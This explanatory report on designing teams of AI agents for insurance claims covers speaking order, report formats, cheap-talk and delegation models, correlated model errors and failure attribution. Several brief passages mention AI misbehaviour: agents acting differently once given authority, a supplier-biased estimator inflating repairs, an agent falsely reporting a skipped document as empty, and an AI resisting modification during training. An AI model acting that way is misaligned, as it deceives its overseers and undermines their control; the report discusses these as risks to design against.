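### Choose the order to suit the deciding agent

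Agents that speak in turn can combine their facts with earlier ones, but they can also repeat earlier mistakes. Park and colleagues measured both effects on 79 problems by editing finished conversations and having a model redo the final decision. In one test, they started with the needed facts that the agents had reported correctly and added the correct inferences the agents had drawn from them. In the other, they kept each original mistake but deleted later sentences that relied on it.

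| Agents' model | Deciding model | Effect of adding correct inferences | Effect of deleting repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | +14.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | +5.7 points | +1.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | +17.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | +8.2 points | +7.6 points |

In the two Qwen3-32B rows, the effects of deleting mistakes could be due to chance. The inferences helped in every row, but they helped GPT-5.5 less, probably because it could work out more of them itself. Some inferences combined a single fact with the answer options that everyone could see, so the figures don't purely measure agents putting their facts together.

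The best order depended on which model made the final decision. Teams that spoke in turn beat teams that reported simultaneously when a Qwen3 model decided, but simultaneous reports did best when GPT-5.5 took over only the final decision.

An insurer with a strong deciding agent should therefore start with simultaneous reports. They are also easier to investigate, because a mistake in one report can't have come from another. If the deciding agent is weaker, having the other agents report in turn may be worth the risk, or the insurer could try a stronger model for only the final decision.

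In the same experiments, deleting sentences that directly proposed an answer lowered success by 5.7 points with Qwen3-32B and 10.8 points with Qwen3-235B, so recommendations helped these models decide. But the hidden-profile tasks show that an early favorite can crowd out facts. A reasonable compromise is for specialists to write their reports before reading one another's, with facts first and any recommendation last.

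### Limit what the deciding agent has to read

Useless messages can greatly lower the success rate. In the tax problems, deleting them raised it from 21.2% to 68.9%. That setting was extreme, because about seven agents on average had only irrelevant documents, and together they wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem. The two agents with needed facts together wrote about 200, so about seven eighths of what the deciding agent read was useless. Even GPT-5.5 did much better without the useless messages.

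Nobody knows in advance which messages will be useless, so a designer can't simply delete them. It is safer to let a specialist reply, in a fixed form of a few words, that it found nothing relevant. Park and colleagues didn't test this, and an agent may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to report. The reply should therefore list what the agent looked for, so that the deciding agent can ask again and an investigator can see what the agent missed. If the insurer uses a separate filter instead, the log should keep the messages the filter removes.

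The specialists may need to read very little. In the lawsuit problems, Park and colleagues limited how much new text each specialist could read before speaking, while the coordinator read everything. GPT-5.5 succeeded 86.2% of the time with no limit. With a limit of 32 tokens, most of which the coordinator's question took up, it succeeded 82.8% to 83.9% of the time.

That result supports sending reports only to the deciding agent by default. It doesn't cover cases where one specialist's work depends on another's, such as when the damage estimator needs the dishwasher's purchase date. In that case, the document reader should send the date directly to the estimator, without the rest of its report.

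The best structure also depends on who holds the facts. Park and colleagues compared the five structures in about 50,000 runs with facts given directly and nearly as many with source documents. In both sets, the differences between structures changed with the distribution of facts (p < 0.001). When one agent held nearly all the facts and received them directly, round robin gained 4.3 points relative to a coordinator that chose the speakers. When the facts came in source documents instead, simultaneous reports lost 4.0 points relative to that coordinator. These shifts are small compared with the 22.9 points that teams lost on average because the facts were divided at all. An insurer that changes which agent reads the invoices should test the structure again, but fixing the questions and the reports probably matters more.

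### Training changes who speaks

Park and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based only on the final decision. On contract problems, training a coordinator and agents together raised their score from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator went from questioning every agent in 80.6% of cases to doing so in all of them, although it wasn't directly rewarded for this. It also did this on merger agreements, which weren't part of the training, but the score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

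In a second experiment, the agents chose the next speaker themselves. Scores on new four-agent finance problems rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and more agents spoke. But in the run the researchers examined closely, the share of needed facts that appeared in the conversation stayed at 63.1%. An insurer that trains its agents should therefore count the facts that reach the deciding agent, since more agents can speak without sharing more of the needed facts.

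### Fixed formats and free text

The remaining choice is whether agents write freely or fill in a form. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) studied a similar choice in human organizations, which develop technical languages, or codes, to save effort. Their main result is that an efficient code uses precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones.

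In the model, which a 2006 version of the paper sets out in detail, a salesperson hears a customer's problem and describes it to an engineer. The two can learn only *K* words. Each word *k* covers nₖ possible problems and comes up with probability pₖ. The engineer then has to find the exact problem among those the word covers, at a cost d(nₖ) that rises with their number. The best code minimizes

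D = Σ pₖ d(nₖ).

Suppose burst pipes cause 70% of a team's claims, storms 15%, leaking appliances 10% and fires 5%. The document reader has two codes for reporting the cause, and the deciding agent does one unit of work for each cause the code could mean. If burst pipes have their own code and the other three causes share one, the expected work is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 units per claim. Assigning two causes to each code would take 2.0 units per claim.

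If a second team has the same number of claims but gets 70% of them from storms and 15% from burst pipes, it would give storms the precise code. A single pair of codes for both teams would take at least 2.0 units per claim, so a common language is worthwhile only if better coordination saves more than 0.4 units per claim. Alternatively, a manager could translate between the two teams' codes. This also favors a hub, where each specialist can have its own format as long as the coordinating agent understands them all, over a peer-to-peer structure, where the agents need a common format.

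Language models have far larger vocabularies than any clerk, so the limit of *K* words hardly applies to them. But interpreting a vague message still takes work and can go wrong. Words with two meanings are especially risky. In 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues describe how the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not, which was one reason each side misunderstood who was allowed in the area. A field called "date" could cause the same kind of mistake in a claims team, because it might refer to the purchase, the invoice or the leak.

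Fixed formats can also cause failures when an agent's reply doesn't fit them. In TeamGym's legal tasks, 276 of 2,608 team runs ended early because the software couldn't interpret an agent's reply. Nearly all of these replies came from two Claude models, and the records don't show whether the models failed to follow the format or ran out of space. A claims system should prompt the agent to try again and, if that fails, pass on the raw text with a warning.

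The model also treats every misunderstanding as equally serious, and an insurer shouldn't. Arson may be rare, but it deserves its own code because confusing it with an accidental fire is so costly. For the claims team, a mixed format makes sense, with fixed fields for common or important facts and free text for the rest. The document reader's report on the burst-pipe claim might look like this:

| Field | Form | Example |
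|---|---|---|
| Facts | Fixed type, value and source | Dishwasher purchase date: March 14; invoice, page 1 |
| Not found | Choices from a fixed list | Dishwasher serial number |
| Doubts about the facts | Free text | The 4 in the date could be a 1 |
| Anything else that could change the decision | Free text | The invoice names someone other than the customer |
| Recommendation, if any | Fixed choice, always last | Ask the customer about the name |

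Software can check the fixed fields, for instance to confirm that each fact has a source. The free-text fields let the agent report facts that nobody expected and state doubts it might otherwise signal through its figures. The insurer can also use them to decide when to change the form. If invoices in another person's name keep appearing as free text, they are common enough to justify their own field.

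## Placing the final decision when agents' interests differ

The structures compared so far were designed for agents that share one objective. When agents in the same system favor different results, the designer also has to consider what each agent would do if it made the final decision.

### How one system ends up with several aims

In the claims team, the fraud checker might be prompted to report every sign of deception, while an agent that talks to customers is prompted to keep them satisfied. Neither prompt includes what a wrong decision costs the insurer. Training can make the agents' aims differ further, because models often learn to agree with the user, who here is the customer. An agent's supplier can also have its own interests. If a repair company supplies the damage estimator, that company earns more from larger repairs and may have instructed its agent to favor them.

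Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that designers should treat a team of AI agents as economists treat an employer and a worker. A principal delegates a task to an agent that has information the principal can't easily observe and may have different goals. Economists call the gap between the intended and actual result agency loss. In a team of AI agents, the coordinating agent is the principal. It doesn't see everything in the other agents' contexts, and reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating.

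Agency loss can come from hidden actions, such as skipping a document and reporting that it contained nothing. It can also come from hidden facts about the agent, as when it behaves well in tests but differently once it has more authority. Economists call these problems moral hazard and adverse selection, and have studied remedies for both. In one of the paper's examples, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. Under a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes it worthwhile for the miner to work hard. Hard work doubles the chance of a rich find to two thirds and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

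The most serious objection is that a language model may have no stable preferences for a bonus to influence. Responding to a similar objection, Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of a rational optimizer may fit agents better than people, because developers train agents to optimize objectives. But a model trained toward an objective doesn't necessarily pursue it in new situations. Hadfield and Koh cite one experiment in which models' choices were consistent with stable preferences and another that found evidence against this. A theory of incentives would hardly have predicted another case they describe, in which developers tuned a model to write insecure code and it then suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

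The objection weakens the case for bonuses more than the case for limits on authority. A payment limit enforced by ordinary code holds whether or not the agent has stable goals. Money can still influence the company that owns an outside agent, though complete honesty may not be worth paying for. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) presents a model in which a contract that fully aligns an adviser's interests is always possible but never the best choice.

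The insurer also needs to know whether the estimator will change its estimates in response to a correction. If the estimates run $500 too high regardless of how they are used, the deciding agent can subtract $500. If the estimator adjusts its estimates to the way the deciding agent uses them, subtracting $500 will push them higher. The insurer can test this by applying a correction to practice claims, showing the estimator the resulting payments, and checking whether its estimates rise.

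### What a biased agent can credibly report

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when the sender does adjust. An informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. Sending a message doesn't directly affect either one's payoff, and the receiver can't verify what it says. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

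Let θ be the true damage, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. The deciding agent chooses a payment *a* and loses (a − θ)². The estimator loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers a payment that exceeds the damage by its bias, *b*. At b = 0.05, it prefers to pay $500 more than the damage.

Exact figures can't survive here. If the deciding agent paid whatever the estimator reported, the estimator would add $500. The deciding agent would learn to subtract $500, and the estimator would then add more. Only rough grades remain credible, and at this bias the most informative message has three:

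| True damage | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1,333 | Low | $667 |
| $1,333 to $4,667 | Medium | $3,000 |
| Above $4,667 | High | $7,333 |

Each payment is the average damage in its grade. When the damage is $1,333, the estimator's preferred payment is $1,833, halfway between $667 and $3,000, so it gains nothing by switching from "low" to "medium". The estimator always has an incentive to exaggerate, so the grades widen toward the top and a high report is less informative than a low one.

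In general, the number of grades is the largest whole number *N* for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the deciding agent's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When the bias b is 0.05, the deciding agent's expected loss is 0.0159. Once b reaches 0.25, no message carries any information. The deciding agent then does best to pay $5,000 every time, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833.

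A slightly unreliable link can help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that at a bias of 0.1, garbling one message in 126 can reduce the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because a low report might be an error, the receiver responds to it less sharply, so the sender has less reason to avoid sending one. An insurer should forgo this gain, because investigators would have to tell deliberate errors from accidental ones.

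### Listening or delegating

The deciding agent could instead let the estimator set the payment. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two arrangements. The estimator then uses everything it knows but always sets the payment *b* too high, so the expected loss is b².

| Bias | Grades in the best message | Loss when listening | Loss when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
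| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The square root of the loss gives a typical error in dollars. At a bias of 0.05, it is about $1,260 when the deciding agent listens to the estimator and $500 when it delegates to the estimator. In this model, delegation gives the smaller error whenever messages carry any information, and it remains the better choice until the bias reaches about 0.289. Above that, the deciding agent does better to ignore the estimator and pay the average.

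Dessein found that keeping a veto over a delegated decision usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. If the deciding agent can reject a payment, the estimator again has a reason to choose its figures strategically. Krishna and Morgan point out that Dessein's result assumes a principal who can commit not to intervene. Software permissions make that commitment easy, but an insurer must answer for its payments and sometimes has legal duties of oversight, so it may not be free to commit.

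The model makes delegation look better than it would be for the claims team because it assumes that the estimator knows the damage exactly, no other agent holds relevant facts, and the bias is constant. Whether to delegate may also matter less when the only options are to pay or refuse. If the deciding agent always follows a one-word recommendation, the result is the same as under delegation.

The model also assumes that the sender can't provide evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which agents can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In those models, the receiver can treat a missing fact as bad news, which gives the sender a reason to disclose everything except the worst. The claims team's report form brings the team closer to this situation by requiring a source for every fact. If software checks that the invoice shows a $900 dishwasher,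 the estimator can still leave the dishwasher out, but it can't inflate the price.

Another option is to limit what the estimator can see. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, restricting the precision of an expert's information can make listening to the expert better than delegating the decision. Suppose the estimator learns only which of ten $1,000 bands the damage falls in. Its preferred payment is $500 above the middle of that band. This is halfway to the payment for the next band, so the estimator gains nothing by naming a higher band. The deciding agent's typical error falls to about $290. But something else has to sort the damage into bands, and if ordinary software can do that reliably, the insurer may not need the estimator.

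Delegation can also affect which facts an agent looks for. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert with the power to decide learns only what serves its own preferred action. An expert who has to persuade a separate decision maker can do better by learning things useful to both, and in those cases the decision maker gains more by listening to the expert than by delegating. This could apply to an agent that chooses which of 40 documents to open.

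Finally, the insurer may be able to change the bias itself. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that training can modify an AI sender's preferences, which most economic models take as fixed. But the agenda warns that an AI that knows it is being trained may try to avoid modification. A retrained estimator therefore needs testing on claims that it can't easily recognize as tests.

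### When several decisions have to fit together

In the earlier example, the agents booking the plumber and the floor layer might each favor their own contractor's schedule. A coordinator could then hear from both agents and set both dates, or the agents could message each other and each set its own contractor's date.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) finds that leaving decisions with two separate sides can be better than centralizing them, even when coordination is extremely important, if the sides' biases are small. As the fit between decisions becomes more important, a central decision-maker pushes both decisions toward a compromise, so each side exaggerates in its reports to the center to pull the compromise its way. Messages between the two sides become more informative, because each has more reason to adapt to the other. Centralizing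 the decisions is better when the biases are large.

The designer can also split the decisions. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) models a principal who gives an informed agent control over one of two activities and keeps control of the other. The agent's messages become more informative if the activities are complements, where more of one makes the other more valuable, and less informative if they are substitutes. For example, larger repairs make inspections more valuable, so an insurer might let the estimator schedule the inspections while the deciding agent sets the repair budget. In the model, the principal benefits from giving up this control only when the conflict is mild and the agent is tempted to overstate.

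A related choice is whether an agent may send messages past its coordinator to someone higher up. Many firms discourage this, and *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) offers a reason. A manager who hires a talented subordinate risks being replaced by that person. The risk grows if the subordinate can talk directly to top management, so the manager may prefer to hire someone weaker. Forbidding messages that skip a level reduces the risk and so encourages good hiring.

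That reason mostly disappears when the coordinator is software that neither hires its specialists nor competes with them for a job. It could return if the coordinator chooses which agents to use and its training rewards it for keeping its position, or if an outside company runs the coordinator and fears losing the contract. Otherwise, the insurer has good reason to allow a few links that skip a level. For example, the fraud checker could send the claims officer a copy of any report that the deciding agent overruled. The officer would have more to read, but would see facts that the deciding agent's summary left out.

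### The officer who approves everything

Giving someone the right to make a decision may have little effect on who actually makes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who lacks the information to judge a proposal will usually approve it as long as the subordinate's interests are reasonably close to the boss's own, which gives the subordinate real authority.

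Suppose the agents send a claims officer recommendations, 6% of which are wrong. The officer has time to read the evidence in one case in ten, catches 80% of the mistakes in those cases, and approves everything else. The share of wrong decisions falls from 6% to about 5.5%. The agents therefore determine the outcome in at least nine tenths of cases, even though the officer signs every decision.

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates put less effort into finding good proposals when they expect to be overruled. An overloaded boss supervises less closely and so can get better proposals. A software agent is unlikely to lose motivation in this way, so the case for keeping an officer busy is weaker in an insurer that uses such agents than in their model.

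Hiding the agents' recommendations for a random sample of claims until the officer has decided is a better test of the officer's control than counting how often the officer overrules the agents. A low overrule rate could mean either good recommendations or careless approval. If the officer disagrees with the agents in 15% of the sampled claims but overrules them in only 1% of the others, the agents are making most of the contested decisions.

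Even when everyone shares one objective, the order of review matters. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Zhong in which each reviewer of a yes-or-no decision may correct a mistake or introduce one. The reviewer with the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose a reviewing agent corrects 60% of wrong decisions and makes 6% of right ones wrong, a ratio of 10. The officer corrects 40% and makes 2% wrong, a ratio of 20. If 10% of decisions start out wrong, 7.5% end up wrong when the officer goes last, compared with 8.7% when the agent does. With the officer alone, 7.8% would end up wrong, so adding the agent's review reduces errors slightly if it comes first and increases them if it comes last.

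### One approval or two

The insurer could require several agents to agree instead of letting one make the final decision. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organizations in which a project needs everyone's approval with those in which any one approval is enough.

Suppose the policy checker and the fraud checker each pass 90% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that both pass a valid claim is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that both pass an invalid one is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both pass an invalid claim is

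p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' rates of passing invalid claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for AI models that check the same statements. With ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. The same formula works for valid claims.

| Rule | Valid claims passed, independent errors | Invalid claims passed, independent errors | Valid claims passed, correlation 0.5 | Invalid claims passed, correlation 0.5 |
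|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% | 85.5% | 19.5% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 51% | 94.5% | 40.5% |

If 900 of every 1,000 claims are valid and the checkers' errors are independent, requiring a second approval stops 21 wrong payments and causes 81 wrong refusals. The second approval is worth requiring only if a wrong payment does at least 3.9 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Otherwise, it is better to pay when either checker approves. A correlation of 0.5 between the checkers' errors halves both counts, so the ratio stays the same.

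The insurer could also send every disagreement to the claims officer. If the checkers' errors were independent, the officer would receive 204 of the 1,000 claims, and the checkers would agree on the wrong answer in 18. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the officer would receive only 102, and the checkers would agree on the wrong answer in 69. A manager might mistake the drop in the officer's workload for an improvement in the checkers.

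### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

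Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to about k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

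Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models in the largest test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, so a designer who measures only those correlations will underestimate how often all the models in a large panel fail together.

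The next table applies measured correlations to the example of two required approvals. The results are only a rough guide for claims, because Gorbett and colleagues measured errors only on false statements, while the other two studies included every question.

| Source and task | Average error correlation | Invalid claims that two required approvals would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 9.0% |
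| Gorbett and colleagues: true or false statements | 0.25 | 14.3% |
| Kohli: whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 17.2% |
| Chen: mixed questions, 15 models | 0.46 | 18.7% |

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Chen's mixed questions, the correlation was 0.528 within a family of models and 0.459 across families. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity and found a larger difference, with 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairs from the same family jointly accepted only slightly more false statements than mixed pairs (9.8% against 8.9%), and a second way of reading the activity reversed the order. Each model's own accuracy mattered more than its family.

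Adding voters doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

There is still a good reason not to let a model check its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than the others'. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed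 pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

For the claims team, the second check should differ in its evidence or method as well as its model. Ordinary code can compare dates and add up invoices, and a person can phone the shop. Human annotators in Kohli's study were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

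The insurer should measure the correlation on its own past claims, separately for valid and invalid ones. When it doesn't know the right answers, it can use a test that Gorbett and colleagues propose. It asks each checker, in separate sessions, whether the customer bought the dishwasher before the leak and whether the customer bought it after. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. Two checkers that both reverse the dates would pass this test, so someone also has to compare a sample of their joint approvals with the original documents.

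## Tracing a bad decision back to its source

When a sample check reveals a wrongly refused claim, the insurer has to find out which agent caused the refusal and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. The communication structure largely determines how many turns an investigator has to search, and the log determines how much they can learn about each turn.

### Counting the turns that could matter

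Suppose one of ten agents makes the final decision. If the other nine each send it one report, the decision's influence set contains nine turns. If all ten post to a shared board for five rounds before the decision, the set contains 50. The number of rounds matters more here than the shape of the network. With a hub that collects five rounds of reports, and one follow-up message from the coordinator between rounds, the influence set contains 49 turns (45 reports and four follow-ups).

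An investigator also has to work out which turns drew on which earlier ones. The one-round hub has only nine hand-offs to examine, one from each report to the decision. On the board, each post can draw on every post from earlier rounds, so there are 1,000 possible hand-offs among the posts and another 50 from the posts to the decision.

A chain of ten agents has nine earlier turns and nine hand-offs, like the one-round hub, but each result builds on the one before, so the investigator can start in the middle. If the fifth agent's result was already wrong, the fault lies with one of the first five. Four such checks are enough to find where the result first went wrong, provided it stayed wrong from then on. In the hub, the investigator may have to check all nine reports, but several people can split the work because no report depends on another.

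These counts cover only the influence agents have on one another through messages. If agents also share a file or a cache, the true influence set may be larger.

### Why results alone can't identify the agent

Suppose 10% of the claims team's decisions are wrong. If the same five agents handle every claim, the insurer can't tell from outcomes alone which agent is at fault, because either an inaccurate document reader or an inaccurate policy checker could produce that error rate. The insurer would learn more by replacing one agent on a random half of the claims. If a better document reader would cut the error rate to 6%, the insurer would need about 720 claims with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even then, it would know only that the old document reader made more mistakes on average, not what went wrong in any one claim.

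In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed incentives when only a team's total output can be observed. Suppose four workers split the value of what they produce equally, and one of them could make an extra check that costs $40 of effort and saves the team $100. The worker's share of the saving is only $25, so the worker skips the check, and nobody can tell from the total who skipped what. Holmström proved that no rule for dividing exactly what the team produces avoids this problem. One remedy is to pay everyone well only if the team reaches a target, and let an outsider keep the money if it doesn't. This can work without identifying who was careless, but careful workers are also penalized when the team misses the target.

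Part of this problem disappears with software agents. A training reward isn't money, so a developer can credit all four agents with the full $100 instead of $25 each. Outside companies that supply agents for a fee still face the sharing problem. Even with the full reward, an agent that did its job well gets a bad score whenever another agent fails, so the score is a poor measure of its own work.

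Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, adds the size of the team to this problem. In the model, the designer sees only a noisy measure of the agents' combined effort,

y = e₁ + … + eₙ + ε,

where the variance of the noise ε is G(n)σ². The function G rises faster than the number of agents, *n*, so each added agent blurs the measure more than the last. The designer chooses both the number of agents and how strongly to tie their rewards to *y*. When measurement gets worse, Ray finds, the better response is mainly to shrink the team. If G(n) is proportional to n², for example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the best team size and leaves the best reward rate unchanged.

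Ray then adds a supervising agent that can reduce the noise by spending resources on monitoring. The supervisor has to spend more as the team grows, and it needs its own incentive to do so. The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that agents respond to bonuses and dislike risk, which may not be true of language models. It also assumes, without showing, that noise grows faster than the team. Its advice to use fewer agents or pay for better records before adjusting rewards still makes sense for an insurer that can't tell its agents' contributions apart.

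### What counts as the cause

Most research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: a step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps unfolded from there. When several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

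*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent overlooked a film in it, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Step 16 is the decisive error, because step 12 was correct and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

The definition works less well when two errors were each enough to cause the failure. In the earlier example, the fraud checker raised a wrong flag and the policy checker wrongly reported that the policy had lapsed. Only the final decision qualifies, because correcting it alone would have led to success. The definition therefore picks out the deciding agent, even though that agent may have acted reasonably on two wrong reports.

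Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) handles this case better by allowing degrees. To find an agent's degree of responsibility, count the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would have made the agent's own action critical to the outcome. The degree is

1/(k + 1).

In a 6–5 vote, each voter in the majority is already critical, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The fraud checker and the policy checker each have a responsibility of 1/2.

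Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't be used as shares of the blame. They also fall when the designer adds voters. Each agent's degree is 1/6 in a unanimous vote of 11 but only 1/11 in a unanimous vote of 21, although the decision is just as wrong. The degrees also depend on the investigator's account of who influenced whom. If ten of the eleven voters copied the first, changing the first vote would have changed them all, so the first voter's degree is 1. An investigator who doesn't know about the copying would calculate 1/6.

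### Dividing the blame for a loss

An insurer may want to divide a loss among its agents, for instance to decide which supplier should bear how much of it. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied such rules in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Let J(π) be the team's expected result when its members follow the policies π. For any group of agents *S*, they ask how much better the team would have done if those agents had acted as well as possible while the others behaved as they did:

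Δ(S) = max J(π′ₛ, π₋ₛ) − J(π),

where the maximum is over all the policies π′ₛ that the group could have followed.

Suppose three agents vote on a valid claim, all three vote to refuse it, and the mistake costs $900. Correcting one vote would have changed nothing, while correcting any two would have saved the $900. The rules divide the loss as follows:

| Rule | How it works | Blame per agent | Total |
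|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What correcting this agent alone would have saved | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley value | What correcting this agent adds, averaged over every order of correcting the agents | $300 | $900 |
| Banzhaf index | What correcting this agent adds, averaged over every group of the other agents | $450 | $1,350 |

The marginal rule assigns no blame to anyone, and the Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there was loss. The Shapley value avoids both problems because the blame it assigns always adds up to the loss, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can assign an agent more blame for improving the team's result.

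For example, suppose a detailed report from the damage estimator is worth $1,000 to the insurer if the deciding agent reads it carefully, and nothing if it doesn't. A one-line summary is worth $200 either way. The deciding agent reads carelessly, so the estimator switches from detailed reports to summaries, and the insurer gains $200. But the estimator's Shapley blame rises from $100 to $400, because careful reading alone could no longer have improved the result. An estimator trained to reduce its blame would go back to sending detailed reports, even though the deciding agent reads them carelessly.

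Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another rule that avoids both faults but leaves part of the loss unassigned. That may be the right compromise for an insurer, since the unassigned part can go to whoever is responsible for the structure as a whole.

All these rules require estimates of what would have happened under many different corrections. With nine turns, there are 512 combinations of turns to correct, and with 50 there are about 1.1 quadrillion. Sampling can make the Shapley value manageable to compute, but someone still has to judge what the best action would have been at each turn. Of the 84 works collected in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), only one explicitly estimates what a single message contributed by considering what would have happened otherwise.

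### How well models find the error

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive error. They usually start with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these runs, 58 come from a hand-built team and have logs averaging 29 steps. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled for each task, and their logs average nine steps.

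Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because one agent often takes many steps. The table lists the two separately. The first three rows come from Liao and colleagues. The last two come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simply asked newer models to find the error.

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
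|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o traces how errors spread | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompting | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompting | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

At first, a model reading the whole log could often identify the agent at fault but was about as good as chance at identifying the faulty step. By late 2026, the best methods identified the step in about 50% of short logs and 35% of long ones. An old model with a better procedure and a new model with a simple prompt performed similarly. The figures for the newer models are rough, since the percentages imply a test on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log changes the score by 3.6 percentage points.

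Liao and colleagues' procedure starts from the wrong answer and works backward through the information that each step used. It then follows the errors forward to see which ones later agents corrected, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates for the source of the failure. The model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. When the researchers removed the tracing and kept only the search for loops, step accuracy on long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

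Deng and colleagues also trace how later steps used earlier ones. With the newer model GLM-5.2, their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of all the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model simply read each whole log in one pass, it found the exact step in only 17.9%, but it came within three steps of the error in 68.5%, compared with 71.7% for their method. If a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, the single pass may be nearly as useful.

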